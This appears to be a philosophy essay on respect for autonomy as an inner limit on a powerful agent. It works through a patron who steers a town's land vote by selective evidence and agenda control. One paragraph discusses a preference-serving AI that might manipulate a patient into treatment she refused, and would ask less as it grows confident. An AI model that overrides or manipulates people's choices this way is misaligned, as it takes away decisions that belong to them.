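# Respect for other people's autonomy as a limit on an agent's power, and the problem of indirect influence

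## What it means for respect to limit power

In moral and political philosophy, a person is autonomous when she runs her own life by reasons and motives that are her own. The principle of respect for autonomy requires treating other people's decisions about their own affairs as theirs to make, and letting those decisions stand even when they look foolish and one could easily reverse them. For example, a doctor respects a patient's autonomy when she accepts his refusal of an operation she thinks he needs.

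An agent (a person, a firm, a government, or anything else that acts on aims) that respects other people's autonomy gives up some uses of its power. It will not take a decision out of someone's hands, even when that would be an easy way to get what it wants. If this is right, a very strong agent need not be a danger to weaker ones, so long as it respects their autonomy. But people's decisions depend on what they know, what they want and what options they have, and a capable agent can change all of these without overruling anyone.

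An agent that respects other people's autonomy restrains itself, whereas laws, rivals and lack of money stop an agent that would otherwise go ahead. John Stuart Mill relied on this contrast in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that people's wish to impose their own opinions on others is "hardly ever kept under restraint by anything but want of power". Since society's power over the individual was growing, he saw no remedy except a barrier of moral conviction. Immanuel Kant's ethics contains a related division, which Wood (2009) describes. Others may enforce a person's juridical duties, for instance by law, but must not enforce her ethical duties, which she has to carry out through her own reason and motives.

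Outer limits on an agent, such as law, weaken as the agent grows more powerful. An inner limit such as respect does not, at least in principle, because more power gives the agent no new reason to do what it was already unwilling to do. The inner limit therefore matters most when the agent is strongest and the outer limits have failed. But it depends on the agent continuing to care, and many philosophers, including Philip Pettit, think this makes it a poor substitute for law. Pettit holds that people are free only when they are not subject to another's will, even a kind one. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) imagines a choice in which every door is open, but a doorkeeper could shut any of them at his discretion. Anyone who walks through does so only with his permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a standard case from the same tradition,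 a well-meaning master who mostly leaves his slaves alone. On Pettit's view, the slaves would be unfree even if respect governed everything the master did, because he would still have power over them.

### Where the claim comes from

In the *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), an attack on religious persecution, Locke wrote that "it is one thing to persuade, another to command". Any good person, including a ruler, may argue with someone he believes to be in error. But a ruler's special power is outward force, and force cannot make anyone believe, so prison and confiscation produce hypocrites. This argument depends on a fact about force, so it gives no protection against an agent that can change beliefs by some other method. Locke had a further argument that applies a little more widely. Even if penalties could change minds, people would have to give up the light of their own reason and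 follow the religion of the court, and since rulers disagree with one another, most subjects would end up following a false one. In the *Second Treatise of Government*, also from 1689, Locke based the principle on the broader claim that people are by nature equal and independent, and that none of them may treat the rest as though they existed for his use.

Kant put a limit of this kind at the centre of his moral theory. His Formula of Humanity, published in 1785, requires us to use the humanity in any person always at the same time as an end, and never merely as a means. Kleingeld explains in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’* that by "humanity" Kant meant the capacity to act on rational principles and to set oneself ends. Kant had no objection to people using one another as means, as when a householder uses a mason to build a house and the mason uses the householder to earn money.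 He did object to a man borrowing money on a promise to repay that he knows he will not keep. The lender hands the money over without being forced or threatened, yet Kant held that the borrower uses him merely as a means, because the lender cannot possibly consent to what the borrower is really doing. Kant's version of the limit therefore covered deception as well as overriding people's choices from the start.

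Kant's readers disagree about what sort of consent his ban on using people merely as means requires, and the extent of the limit depends on the answer. Kleingeld reads the ban as a constraint on the agent's own reasoning. The agent must, on principle, make his use of other people conditional on their genuine, actual consent, which excludes consent obtained by deceit or manipulation. Kleingeld imagines a dictator who picks victims for lethal experiments, one of whom agrees because he believes the results will benefit mankind. The dictator carries on exactly as before. The victim's agreement plays no part in what she does, so it would be odd to say that he is the one victim she does not use merely as a means. On this reading the limit is internal in a strong sense, because other people's consent must help determine how the agent acts. A rival reading, which Derek Parfit gave while criticising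 Kant, asks only whether people *could* rationally consent. Parfit thought this much looser test would permit pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five others, and an agent who adopted it could override many actual refusals. Kleingeld replies that Kant never reasons this way and, for example, condemned theft without exception.

Kant's prohibition is usually taken as a side constraint, a rule that excludes an act however much good it would do. Mill reached a similar limit by arguing from utility "in the largest sense", and he gave up any appeal to abstract right. His principle is that others may exercise power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to someone else. The person's own good justifies reasoning with him, persuading him or entreating him, but not compelling him or making him suffer if he does otherwise.

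Mill restricted the principle to people "in the maturity of their faculties". That excluded children and whole societies he considered backward, for which he thought despotism legitimate if it aimed at improvement and achieved it. The exclusion shows that any limit of this kind is weak when the powerful party also decides who is competent to choose, because that party can escape the limit by judging people incompetent.

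Much influence also does not clearly fit Mill's contrast between persuading and compelling. Grill (2012), in *Paternalism*, notes that Mill accepted taxes on vices if the government needed the revenue, although a tax does not work by argument. More recently, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have defended arranging people's options so that they choose what is good for them. They claim that this interferes with nobody as long as everyone remains free to pick something else. Grill complicates this claim by noting that, on matters from medical treatment to retirement savings, people often have no settled preference apart from how somebody presents the options to them.

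### Power that overrides no one

Power here means the ability to bring about what one wants, including through what other people do. An agent can have this ability without using it. In an encyclopedia entry, the sociologist Steven Lukes (2012) describes how students of politics came to recognize more forms of power. In 1961 Robert Dahl published a study of New Haven, Connecticut, in which he and his colleagues looked for a ruling elite by asking whose preferences regularly won in the city's key decisions. Different groups won on different issues, so they concluded that there was no such elite. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that power also lies in settling which issues come up for decision at all, so that some grievances never get a hearing. Lukes added a third form of power, getting other people to want what one wants them to want. This can prevent a conflict from arising, and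 Lukes suggests that power is arguably more effective the less anyone notices it.

He admits that his third view has a problem of evidence, because when nobody objects, an observer has trouble telling whether people agree freely or whether someone has shaped their agreement. They may also not agree at all. The political scientist James Scott argued, from studies of slavery, serfdom and prison camps, that apparent acceptance is often a performance, and that subordinates keep up their dissent in private. An observer therefore cannot conclude from silence alone that hidden power has shaped what people think.

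Not all of the three ways of having power involve direct interference, which here means forcing, threatening or overruling someone. Indirect influence changes a person's decision by changing the factors behind it, while the decision remains formally hers. Pettit's account of how one agent can hinder another's choice helps to distinguish the two. An agent can remove an option, replace it with a different one by attaching a penalty, or misrepresent it. Locking a door removes an option and a threat replaces one, and both are direct. A lie about what is behind the door misrepresents an option, and it is indirect because the person still chooses. Pettit treats an offer she is free to refuse differently, because it leaves the old options in place and adds one.

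Suppose a town owns a stretch of common land. Locke remarked that in England no one could enclose such land without the consent of all his fellow-commoners, because the law had left it common by agreement. This town will decide by vote whether to sell. A rich patron wants the sale. He will never force or threaten a voter or overrule a result, and he has sincerely sworn to abide by every vote. He also has great resources and is unusually good at foreseeing what people will do if circumstances change. How much power has the oath taken away from him?

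Respecting a town's vote on whether to sell its land takes away some of a would-be buyer's power. He cannot fence the land in, send men to frighten the voters, or have a lost vote set aside. But if he owns the mill where half the town works, and foresees that the town would vote to sell within a year of the mill's closing, he may still close it and say nothing about the land. The problem also arises for agents with good motives. The forum post *Consent across power differentials* is about an agent who has a great deal of control over someone and wants, out of love or a strong sense of morality, to respect that person's wishes. Its example is a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in different settings. She can manipulate any sign she might use to check that she is respecting the child's wishes, even without meaning to. The post's tentative suggestions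 include removing the difference in power as far as possible, and the bleaker thought that wishes may not be solid enough to be what we respect.

### What there is to respect

Whether the patron can close the mill and still keep his commitment to the town depends on what he agreed to respect, and "autonomy" has several meanings. The philosopher Joel Feinberg found at least four, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) lists: the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, a personal ideal, and a set of rights that express a person's sovereignty over herself. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998), the other meanings plausibly derive from the capacity, because someone who exercises it effectively is in the condition of autonomy, and the ideal consists of the character traits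 that go with it.

A voter in the town can have one of these without another. She may have a good capacity for judgement but be too frightened or ill-informed this month to exercise it. She still has the right to vote. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy: Normative* points out that people generally hold such a right because of their potential for self-government or their dignity as persons, not because of how well they are currently managing. The article also distinguishes autonomy from freedom in the sense of an absence of constraint. A person can be free to act as she wishes and still not be autonomous, if the wishes are not really hers.

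Most accounts of what makes a choice someone's own include two kinds of conditions. *Competency* conditions concern abilities such as rational thought and self-control, and freedom from serious disorder or systematic self-deception. *Authenticity* conditions require that the desires a person acts on are in some sense her own. Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin offered an influential test, on which a desire is a person's own if, on reflection, she wants to be moved by it. A smoker's craving fails this test if she wishes she didn't have it. Critics answer that whoever shaped a person's desires may also have shaped her reflections on them, so some theorists, including John Christman, look at how the desire came about. This matters for the patron, because even if the townspeople later say they are glad they sold, that does not settle whether the choice was theirs.

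Many accounts also require conditions outside the person, such as a range of worthwhile options, which Joseph Raz made prominent. Marina Oshana considers such external conditions necessary for autonomy, while Christman holds that autonomy depends on the person's own competence and authenticity, whatever her surroundings allow. Philosophers distinguish basic autonomy, which an account should grant to most adults, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody attains. Respect should not require the ideal kind, because the patron could then dismiss every voter in town.

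The patron might respect two things. One is the townspeople's *formal rights*, their recognised say over the land, which they can exercise without being forced, threatened or overruled. The other is the *conditions of autonomous choice*, which make their votes their own: sound judgement, adequate options, and independence from other people's control. Independence includes freedom from manipulation, which is roughly influence that stops short of force and threats but still wrongs or misuses a person as a chooser, though its exact definition is disputed. If the patron has sworn to respect only the rights, he keeps his oath as long as nobody coerces the voters and he abides by the count, and he may do what he likes with his mill. If he has sworn to respect the conditions as well, he has to consider how closing the mill would affect the voters' ability to say no.

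## Respect as a rule and respect as a goal

Suppose the patron could pay the clerk to swap a ballot after a voter has cast it. This would overrule the voter, so it would break the patron's oath whether he swore to respect only the town's rights or also the conditions of its choices. He could hold his commitment in two ways. He might refuse to swap ballots whatever he stands to gain, or he might consider swapping them bad and weigh that against everything else he cares about.

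Robert Nozick, an American libertarian philosopher, introduced the term *side constraint* in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). An agent with a side constraint rules out acts that violate it, then chooses among the rest according to his other aims. An agent who has respect as a goal considers every available act, scores each by its outcome, subtracts something for any disrespect involved, and chooses the one with the highest total.

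Say the town is about to reject the sale by one vote. The sale is worth 10 to the patron, and he minds swapping a ballot as much as he would mind losing 4. He could also hold some public meetings, which would cost him 1 and have a 30 per cent chance of winning over the voter he needs.

| Act | Expected gain from the sale | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the vote alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold public meetings | 3 | 1 | 2 |
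| Swap one ballot | 10 | 4 | 6 |

A patron with the goal swaps the ballot. A patron with the rule strikes out the bottom row and holds the meetings.

The goal does restrain him a little. If he needed three swapped ballots to win, they would count 12 against the plan and he would drop it. But each ballot counts the same however large the prize is. If the land were worth 100 to him and swapping were the only way to get it, he would swap up to 24 ballots. This is a standard complaint about consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one that does most to promote good outcomes. *Consequentialism* (Cummiskey 2020) notes that this view seems to imply that principle alone never rules out any act.

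A heavy penalty on each swapped ballot doesn't turn the goal into a rule. A penalty of 1,000 would stop the patron from swapping a ballot to get this land, but it wouldn't stop him from swapping one to prevent more swaps. Suppose a rival is about to swap three ballots and the patron has no time to warn anyone. He knows that the clerk will lock the ballot box as soon as one false ballot turns up, so he can stop the rival by swapping one himself and letting the clerk find it. If each swapped ballot carries a penalty of *c*, the total is 3*c* if he does nothing and *c* if he swaps one. Raising *c* doesn't change which total is smaller. A patron who wants as few swapped ballots as possible will therefore swap one, however much he hates it, while a patron with the rule will refuse, even though the rival then swaps three.

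If the patron's goal is to minimize only the ballots he swaps himself, he would still swap one today to avoid swapping three next year. A rule against swapping ballots forbids today's swap whatever it would prevent, and giving the total more weight in his goal would not have the same effect.

Nozick called the view that tries to minimise violations "something like a utilitarianism about rights", as Pettit (2001) explains in *Non-consequentialism and Political Philosophy*. Pettit's example is a state that silences a fascist group because the group would drastically reduce free speech among minorities. That state treats free speech as a goal, whereas a state that treated it as a constraint would let the group speak. Rawling, in *Deontology*, quotes Thomas Nagel's remark that reasons of this kind limit what we may do for "either relative or neutral goals". The remark covers both of the patron's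 cases, since the sale is a relative goal, private to him, and a clean vote is a neutral goal anyone might share.

Pettit also observes that a private person can protect a principle by breaking it only in odd circumstances, while a state can easily be in a position to do so. The same presumably goes for any very powerful agent. A poor man in the town would hardly ever be able to prevent three frauds by committing one. So the more an agent can do, the more often it matters whether its respect is a rule or a goal.

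Philosophers often describe the difference as *honouring* a value versus *promoting* it. To honour a value is to respect it in one's own conduct, and to promote it is to act so that there is more of it. Philosophical Disquisitions (2009), a philosophy blog, borrows an example from Pettit about someone who thinks the study of history is the ultimate good. She would honour it by studying history herself, but she might promote it better by going into banking and paying for other people's degrees.

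### Whether it is irrational to refuse

The patron with the rule thinks that swapping ballots is bad, yet he allows three swaps when he could have limited them to one. This looks irrational, and it is hard to explain why it isn't. The natural explanation is that swapping even one ballot fails to respect a person, but the consequentialist can agree that this is very bad and conclude that there should be as little of it as possible. McNaughton and Rawling (1998), in *On Defending Deontology*, credit Samuel Scheffler with seeing that the consequentialist can treat any other value in the same way, and they call this move the "consequentialist vacuum cleaner". Deontology is the rival view that some acts are wrong even when they would do the most good.

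In a doctoral thesis, Bruns (2021) splits the problem into two puzzles, and solving one tends to make the other harder to solve. To show that refusing is rational, a deontologist must identify a value that reducing the number of harms would not serve. But when several people face severe harm, it seems wrong to care about anything except reducing it. Bruns answers by giving people's moral standing priority over what might happen to them. A swapped ballot is not a severe harm, so the second puzzle has less force in the town.

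Nozick's answer was that people are separate individuals, each with a life to shape by some overall plan, and that nobody may sacrifice one of them for the benefit of others. Pettit agrees that this matters a great deal, but he doesn't think it supports a constraint. If it is important that nobody violates people's rights, it is important no matter who violates them. The three voters whom the rival is about to cheat are separate people too. Pettit's argument seems right, so the defender of the rule needs a further reason why the patron should spare the one.

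Some defenders of the rule say that agents who may break rules for good ends will abuse the permission, or that the public will stop trusting them. Pettit accepts both as good reasons, and he wants firm constraints on state officials for reasons like these. But both justify the rule by its results, and McNaughton and Rawling call rules justified that way "ersatz constraints". In ordinary life this may make little difference, since someone who distrusts his own calculations will act much like someone who keeps the rule on principle. It could matter a lot with the patron, who is unusually good at predicting results. He has less reason to distrust his calculations, and he will sometimes be right that breaking the rule would help. So a rule that rests on an agent's fallibility gives the least protection against the most capable agents. The argument from public trust is stronger, although a patron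 who was sure that nobody would find out could set it aside.

McNaughton and Rawling follow W. D. Ross, a British philosopher of the 1930s, who denied that the good determines what is right. Ross pointed out that my neighbours are not merely people I might benefit. I may have made one of them a promise, and I should keep it even if breaking it would lead other people to keep more promises. McNaughton and Rawling extend this to constraints. If I torture someone, I stand in a different relation to him than if I fail to stop his torturer, and I should avoid that relation almost whatever the consequences. They admit that this does not prove that there are constraints. They take the prohibition as basic, and reply that consequentialists also start from a claim they don't argue for, namely that all moral reasons come from the value of outcomes. Pettit thinks that falling back on intuition like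 this is "little more than a refusal to join debate". It is hard to see a neutral way to settle the matter, and an agent's restraint may depend on which starting point he finds obvious.

Nagel, Frances Kamm and Warren Quinn tried to give a better defence. They argued that people who may not be violated, even to prevent more violations, have a valuable status that they would otherwise lack. McNaughton and Rawling object that the status could be valuable without people having it. They add that this defence would mean weighing the status against other goods, which could outweigh it.

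Nozick also allowed that one might break a constraint to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". The survey chapter *Deontology* contrasts deontologists who make such exceptions with Kant, who held that lying is wrong even to prevent a murder. An exception for catastrophes does not turn the rule back into a goal, because the patron would still refuse to swap one ballot to save three. But somebody has to judge what counts as a catastrophe. A far-sighted agent will foresee disasters that nobody else can check, and if he is also the judge, he can use them to justify breaking the rule.

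### Respect that calculation spoils

Pettit rejects constraints as a foundation for morality, but he does not think that one can respect people by weighing good results against bad ones. In *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, Pettit (2024) argues that some of the goods people give each other depend on the attitude behind the act. A colleague who helps you move house to win your favour gives you help, but a friend who does so also gives you something to rely on, because the friend would have helped even if it had been inconvenient. Similarly, to respect you I have to let you make your own decisions and be disposed to do so across a wide range of circumstances. A patron who leaves the ballots alone because swapping them would do more harm than good hasn't respected the town, even though it gets an honest count. So a consequentialist who wants to promote respect has to become a respectful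 person, and cannot decide each case by its results.

Pettit uses this point against the idea that consequentialists would disrespect one person to spread respect among many. Other people's respect depends on their dispositions, so disrespecting one person would have to change those dispositions, and he doubts that it could. If the clerk locks the box, the rival is no more respectful, since he would still have swapped the ballots if he could, and now the patron has failed to respect someone as well. If the patron wants as little disrespect as possible, in Pettit's sense of the word, he should leave the ballot alone.

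This answer is neat but limited. The patron may care about the number of false ballots as well as about attitudes, in which case the comparison of one with three matters again. Pettit's doubt is also about what an ordinary person could achieve. An agent who was very good at changing people might make a dozen cheats honest by committing one outrage.

Pettit's respectful agent also keeps some control in reserve. He acts out of habit, without checking each time whether respect is for the best, but he goes back to weighing consequences if a "red flag" goes up, such as when a friend wants help moving a body rather than furniture, or when a parent is about to abuse a child. Most people would agree that these are red flags, but on this account the town can decide for itself only until something strikes the patron as one.

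### Autonomy as something people can claim

Stephen Darwall thinks respect for autonomy is mainly a matter of what people may demand from each other. In *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will* (2006), he imagines a middle-aged woman who has moved back in with her parents, who keep urging her to eat her broccoli. They may have considered how much making her own choices matters to her wellbeing and concluded that she would still be better off eating it. Darwall thinks they would almost certainly be wrong, but his main objection is that what she eats is up to her, and by treating the question as one about her welfare they have already failed to respect her. With a young enough child, they could properly decide on the basis of welfare alone.

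On this view, autonomy is a benefit that anyone has some reason to bring about, and it is also something a person has the authority to claim. Darwall compares two things the daughter might say to her parents. She could try to convince them that she would be happier if she chose her own food, which would be like advice, because it would give them evidence about what is good for her. Or she could tell them to back off. This would give them a reason to do so that exists only because she has the standing to demand it, and she could hold them to account if they ignored her. Darwall calls such reasons *second-personal*, since one person addresses them to another.

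Darwall tests the difference on a case like the patron's, except that the number of interferences is the same whatever you do. Suppose B will interfere with C unless you interfere with A, which would shock B into leaving C alone. If autonomy were only a good to promote, you would have no reason on balance to prefer either course. But if A has a claim on you to respect her autonomy, you have a reason not to interfere with her yourself.

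This also gives Darwall a reply to the charge of irrationality, which assumes that every reason to act is a reason to want some outcome. When one person makes a demand of another, both assume that the second can act on it just by accepting the first's authority, without first asking which outcome would be best. In the town, the three voters have a claim against the rival not to swap their ballots. They might also ask the patron for help, but they can hardly demand that he help by swapping a fourth voter's ballot, because they have no authority over her vote. This seems a better account of the refusal than Nozick's, since it explains why the fourth voter's claim is against the patron in particular. It leaves open how strong the claim is. Darwall allows that other reasons might outweigh it, so his argument supports something weaker than an absolute rule.

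A person who has a claim can waive it. In *A Conversive Theory of Respect*, Pettit holds that nobody disrespects a person by treating her in a way she willingly accepts at the time, provided that refusing was an acceptable alternative. This qualification is harmless for most agents, but the patron can exploit it because he is good at getting people to accept things.

### Valuing choices only as a means

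An agent might have no interest in overruling anyone and simply want people to get what they prefer. Wright (2023) objects to this approach in *Humanity Compatible*, a paper on artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines that try to satisfy people's preferences while remaining uncertain what those are, which gives them an incentive to ask before acting. Wright considers a patient who refuses a treatment because she fears the pain, although she knows it would be good for her overall. Such a machine might decide that she really wants the treatment, and then force or manipulate her into it. If she strongly prefers that nobody manipulate her, it might hold back, but Wright thinks it would still be treating her like a child who won't take her medicine, valuing her agreement only as a means to her overall good. Wright would rather have an agent that first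 respects her refusal and then helps her with the fear.

The complaint is Kantian. Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, describes its general form, which is that anyone who denies an adult the right to make her own mistakes treats her as a means to her own good. Utilitarians would deny that they lack respect for people. Eggleston, in *Consequentialism and Respect*, identifies two basic strategies for defending act utilitarianism, the view that one should always do whatever produces the most wellbeing. One of them starts from the idea of treating individuals respectfully. A defender of the preference-serving agent could also say that people care a lot about who decides, and that the agent can count this preference along with their others. In most everyday cases, the agent would then behave well.

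Even so, such an agent treats people's choices largely as evidence of what they want, and that evidence matters less if the agent already has better evidence. On Russell's proposal, as Wright describes it, the machine has less incentive to ask as it becomes more certain of what people want. If the patron cared only about satisfying the town's wishes, and could predict them more accurately than a vote would reveal them, he might see no reason to hold the vote. But if he thinks the voters have a claim to decide, his prediction can't replace the vote, however accurate it is, because they have not yet decided anything.

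### How secure an inner limit is

In a 1969 paper on moral responsibility, Harry Frankfurt imagined a man called Black who wants another man, Jones, to do a certain thing. Black would rather keep this hidden, so he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. Black is an excellent judge of what Jones will decide, and he will step in only if Jones is going to decide differently, to make sure that Jones does what he wants. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is fully responsible, even though he could not have done anything else.

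The patron could be in Black's position. He has the clerk on his payroll and expects the town to sell, and it does. If Frankfurt is right, the townspeople sold their land by their own decision, even though they could not have kept it. So a choice can be someone's own even if the other party does not respect it. Pettit's account of respect explains why. He compares respect that an agent gives only while it suits him to fair-weather friendship, which he calls fake.

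A patron who holds respect as a goal behaves much like Black. Let *p* be the chance that the town will vote to sell without interference. He gains 10 × (1 − *p*) and loses 4 by swapping a ballot, so he swaps one only when *p* is below 0.6. He therefore interferes only when the town seems likely enough to vote against what he wants. If the town has always tended to agree with him, its past votes don't distinguish him from a patron who would never touch a ballot. Votes that he badly wanted to win but lost are much better evidence that he wouldn't interfere.

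Suppose the patron really has the rule and would leave the ballots alone in every case. Pettit would still say that the people of the town are not free, because the patron could swap the ballots if he chose, just as he would say that the slaves of the kind master are not free because of what their master could do. Pettit calls the freedom the townspeople lack non-domination. He allows that other people's attitudes can give someone part of the assurance she needs to make her own decisions, but he thinks the law should ideally reinforce that assurance.

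Many people find this too severe. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the older view that interference is what takes freedom away, reply that freedom depends on how probable interference is. A town whose patron is very unlikely to interfere is much freer than one whose patron swaps ballots every year, and a theory that calls both towns dominated leaves out this important difference. Pettit's recent work supports part of this reply. He argues that an agent's firm disposition gives people something they can count on beyond what the agent actually does, and lets them live without wariness. So both sides can agree that the patron's goodwill is worth having.

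They still disagree about whether it gives the town security. Suppose the patron has a 1 per cent chance of giving way to temptation at each vote, independent of earlier votes. Over fifty votes, the chance that he gives way at least once is about 40 per cent. The voters can neither observe nor improve these odds. He may also change his mind, or leave his money and his clerk to a less scrupulous son. His restraint still has some value, but a sensible town would not rely on it alone. It could give three people a key each to the ballot box and have outsiders count the votes. That would protect the ballots from the patron and his heirs, but he would still own the mill.

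## How a choice can be steered without being overridden

Suppose the town puts three locks on the ballot box, and the patron never goes near it. Each voter can vote as she likes, and the result stands. How much this reduces his power depends on what a right to vote protects, and economists who study collective decisions have described rights in two ways.

In 1970, Amartya Sen defined rights in terms of preferences. If two possible states of the world differ only in something that is a woman's own business, such as the colour of her bedroom walls, she has a right over the matter if society ranks higher whichever state she prefers. Sen proved that even a few such rights can conflict with the principle that society should prefer whatever everybody prefers, and many critics blamed his definition. Peter Gärdenfors and Robert Sugden, and later Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura,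 developed a suggestion of Nozick's and described rights as *game forms* instead.

A game form consists of a list of people, the moves each may make, and a rule that fixes an outcome for every combination of moves. In the town, the people are the voters, each may vote to sell or to keep, and the majority decides. A game also includes what the players want, which these theorists deliberately leave out. Pattanaik and Xu (2006) accordingly class such rights as action-based and free of preferences. This fits ordinary cases well. If the woman wants green walls and picks up a tin of white paint by mistake, she gets a colour she doesn't want, but nobody has infringed her right to choose.

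On this view, her right is just as intact if the shopkeeper puts the green tins where he knows she won't look. Her move depends on what she believes, what she wants and what she would lose by each choice, and a game form contains none of these. *Individual Rights and Legal Validity*, a paper on the formal theory of rights, argues for putting preferences back into the model. That would help with the hidden tins, because she doesn't get the colour she prefers, but it wouldn't help if the shopkeeper had got her to prefer white.

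The patron can keep to his permitted moves and leave the voters free to make theirs, yet still influence what they find out, the order in which they decide, what they lose by refusing, what they want, and who they are.

### Choosing what people find out

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how far someone can sway a perfectly rational person who knows that he is trying to. In its example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and minds both mistakes equally, so she convicts if she thinks the chance of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she could go either way, and the model assumes that she convicts.) Both start out thinking the chance is 0.3. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses, but he must then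 report everything he finds.

If he finds out nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he orders an investigation that settles the question, she convicts 30 per cent of the time. He does best with something cruder. Suppose the culprit left blood at the scene, and three people in seven have that blood group. Every guilty defendant will match, and so will three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, he can expect this:

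| | Blood group matches | Blood group doesn't match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The judge knows that half the defendants who match are guilty, so when she hears of a match she puts the chance of guilt at 0.5 and convicts. She convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty and that the prosecutor chose the test to get more convictions.

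The prosecutor can't raise the chance of conviction above 60 per cent. Before a rational person sees evidence, the average of the beliefs she might end up with has to equal her current belief. Otherwise she could already predict which way she would change her mind, and should have changed it. Let *p* be her starting belief in guilt, *t* the lowest belief at which she convicts, and *q* the chance that she convicts. Her belief is at least *t* when she convicts and at least 0 when she acquits. So *p* ≥ *q* × *t*, and *q* can be at most *p* / *t*, which here is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. To reach that limit, the prosecutor has to leave her certain of innocence whenever she acquits and only just willing to convict whenever she convicts, as the blood test does.

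The ceiling protects people with firm opinions. If the judge had started with a 0.05 probability of guilt, no honest investigation could have produced more than 10 per cent convictions. She is also safer if she is stricter. If she needs a probability of 0.9 to convict, the prosecutor can get at most 33 per cent convictions, barely more than the 30 per cent he would get by revealing everything. Robertson studied judges who especially dread convicting the innocent and found that the prosecutor still gains even when the dread is extreme, provided he doesn't underestimate it. If he does, and designs his test to bring her to 0.5 when she needs 0.6, she never convicts.

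The blood test doesn't make the judge right any more often. With no investigation, she acquits everyone and is right 70 times in 100. With the test, she is right about 30 of her 60 convictions and all 40 of her acquittals, which is again 70. A test that settled the question would have made her right every time. The prosecutor told her only true things, and she used them as well as anyone could, but only he benefited.

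The prosecutor's plan also depends on his honesty. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) points out that if he were free to say whatever he liked, the judge would ignore him and always acquit. She listens because he has to report whatever the test shows. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication, even one that allows lying, would give him a larger gain. Lying does better only against someone who wrongly trusts the liar. They also mention real settings that come close to their assumption, such as medical trials that researchers must register in advance and studies of smoking that tobacco companies commission from third parties.

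The patron can do the same thing with the common. Suppose the voters put the chance that it will soon flood too often to be worth keeping at 0.3, and would sell if they put it at 0.5 or higher. He pays for a survey that will always predict flooding if the land will flood, and will predict it with probability 3/7 if the land won't. He publishes the method and the full result. The town votes to sell with probability 0.6. His plan depends on nobody else paying for surveys, so the town could spoil it by hiring its own surveyor. The ceiling of 0.6 also assumes that voters reason perfectly. Real people don't, and only experiments can show how far they can be swayed.

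### Choosing the order of the votes

Suppose the council has made the patron its chairman, and he decides the order in which it takes motions. The three voters, a baker, a teacher and a farmer, can keep the common, lease it to the patron, or sell him half.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | keep | sell half | lease |
| Teacher | sell half | lease | keep |
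| Farmer | lease | keep | sell half |

Each of them has perfectly clear preferences, but together they go round in a circle. The baker and the teacher prefer selling half to leasing, the teacher and the farmer prefer leasing to keeping, and the baker and the farmer prefer keeping to selling half. Whatever the town does, a majority would rather do something else. If the council puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, the chairman can have any result he likes:

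| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| lease or keep | lease | lease or sell half | sell half |
| keep or sell half | keep | keep or lease | lease |
| sell half or lease | sell half | sell half or keep | keep |

Such circles are almost inevitable in more complicated decisions, as McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*. Suppose that proposals can vary along several dimensions, such as the number of acres and the price, and that no two voters' preferences coincide even over a small range of proposals. Then a chain of majority votes can generally lead from almost any proposal to almost any other. A chairman could even lead the voters to a result that they all like less than the one they started with.

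But this assumes that people vote sincerely, choosing the option they like better at each vote without thinking about what comes next. If they look ahead, the first order in the table fails. The farmer prefers leasing to keeping, but she can see that in the second vote leasing would lose to selling half and keeping would beat it. So she votes to keep, as does the baker, and the patron gets no land. If he knows that they look ahead, though, he can use the second order. Everyone foresees that keeping would lose to leasing, so the first vote is really a choice between leasing and selling half, and the baker and the teacher choose to sell half. With three voters and three options, then, the patron can still get what he wants when the voters look ahead, but he has to use a different order.

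Foresight protects voters better when there are more options. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that voters who look ahead can put many results out of a chairman's reach, and Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, expect plausible agendas to lead to policies near the centre of the possible range. This seemed a reassuring answer to McKelvey until *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* objected that it covered only one type of agenda. When all the types that parliaments commonly use are allowed, the paper argued, the person setting the agenda has more influence, even over voters who look ahead.

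Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) raise a stronger objection in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*. Earlier models mostly assumed that the chairman must announce his whole list of motions in advance. Ali and colleagues let him choose each motion after seeing the result of the last one, and don't let him commit to a plan. Their example fits the town if we add a fourth option, selling the patron everything, which each of the three voters ranks immediately below keeping the land. The patron prefers buying everything to buying half, and buying half to a lease. The town starts out keeping the land and votes three times. In each vote, the patron proposes a change to whatever the town has settled on so far, and the result of the last vote is final.

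We can find the outcome by working backwards from the last vote. If the town is still keeping the land by then, he will propose a lease, and the teacher and the farmer will pass it. If it has settled on a lease, he will propose selling half, and the baker and the teacher will pass that. If it has settled on selling half, he will propose selling everything, which both the baker and the farmer prefer. In the first vote, he proposes a lease. If the voters refuse, he can use the two remaining votes to move the town to a lease and then to selling half. If they accept, he can use those votes to move it to selling half and then to selling everything. The first vote is therefore a choice between selling half and selling everything, so the baker and the farmer vote for the lease. They pass the second and third motions for the same reason.

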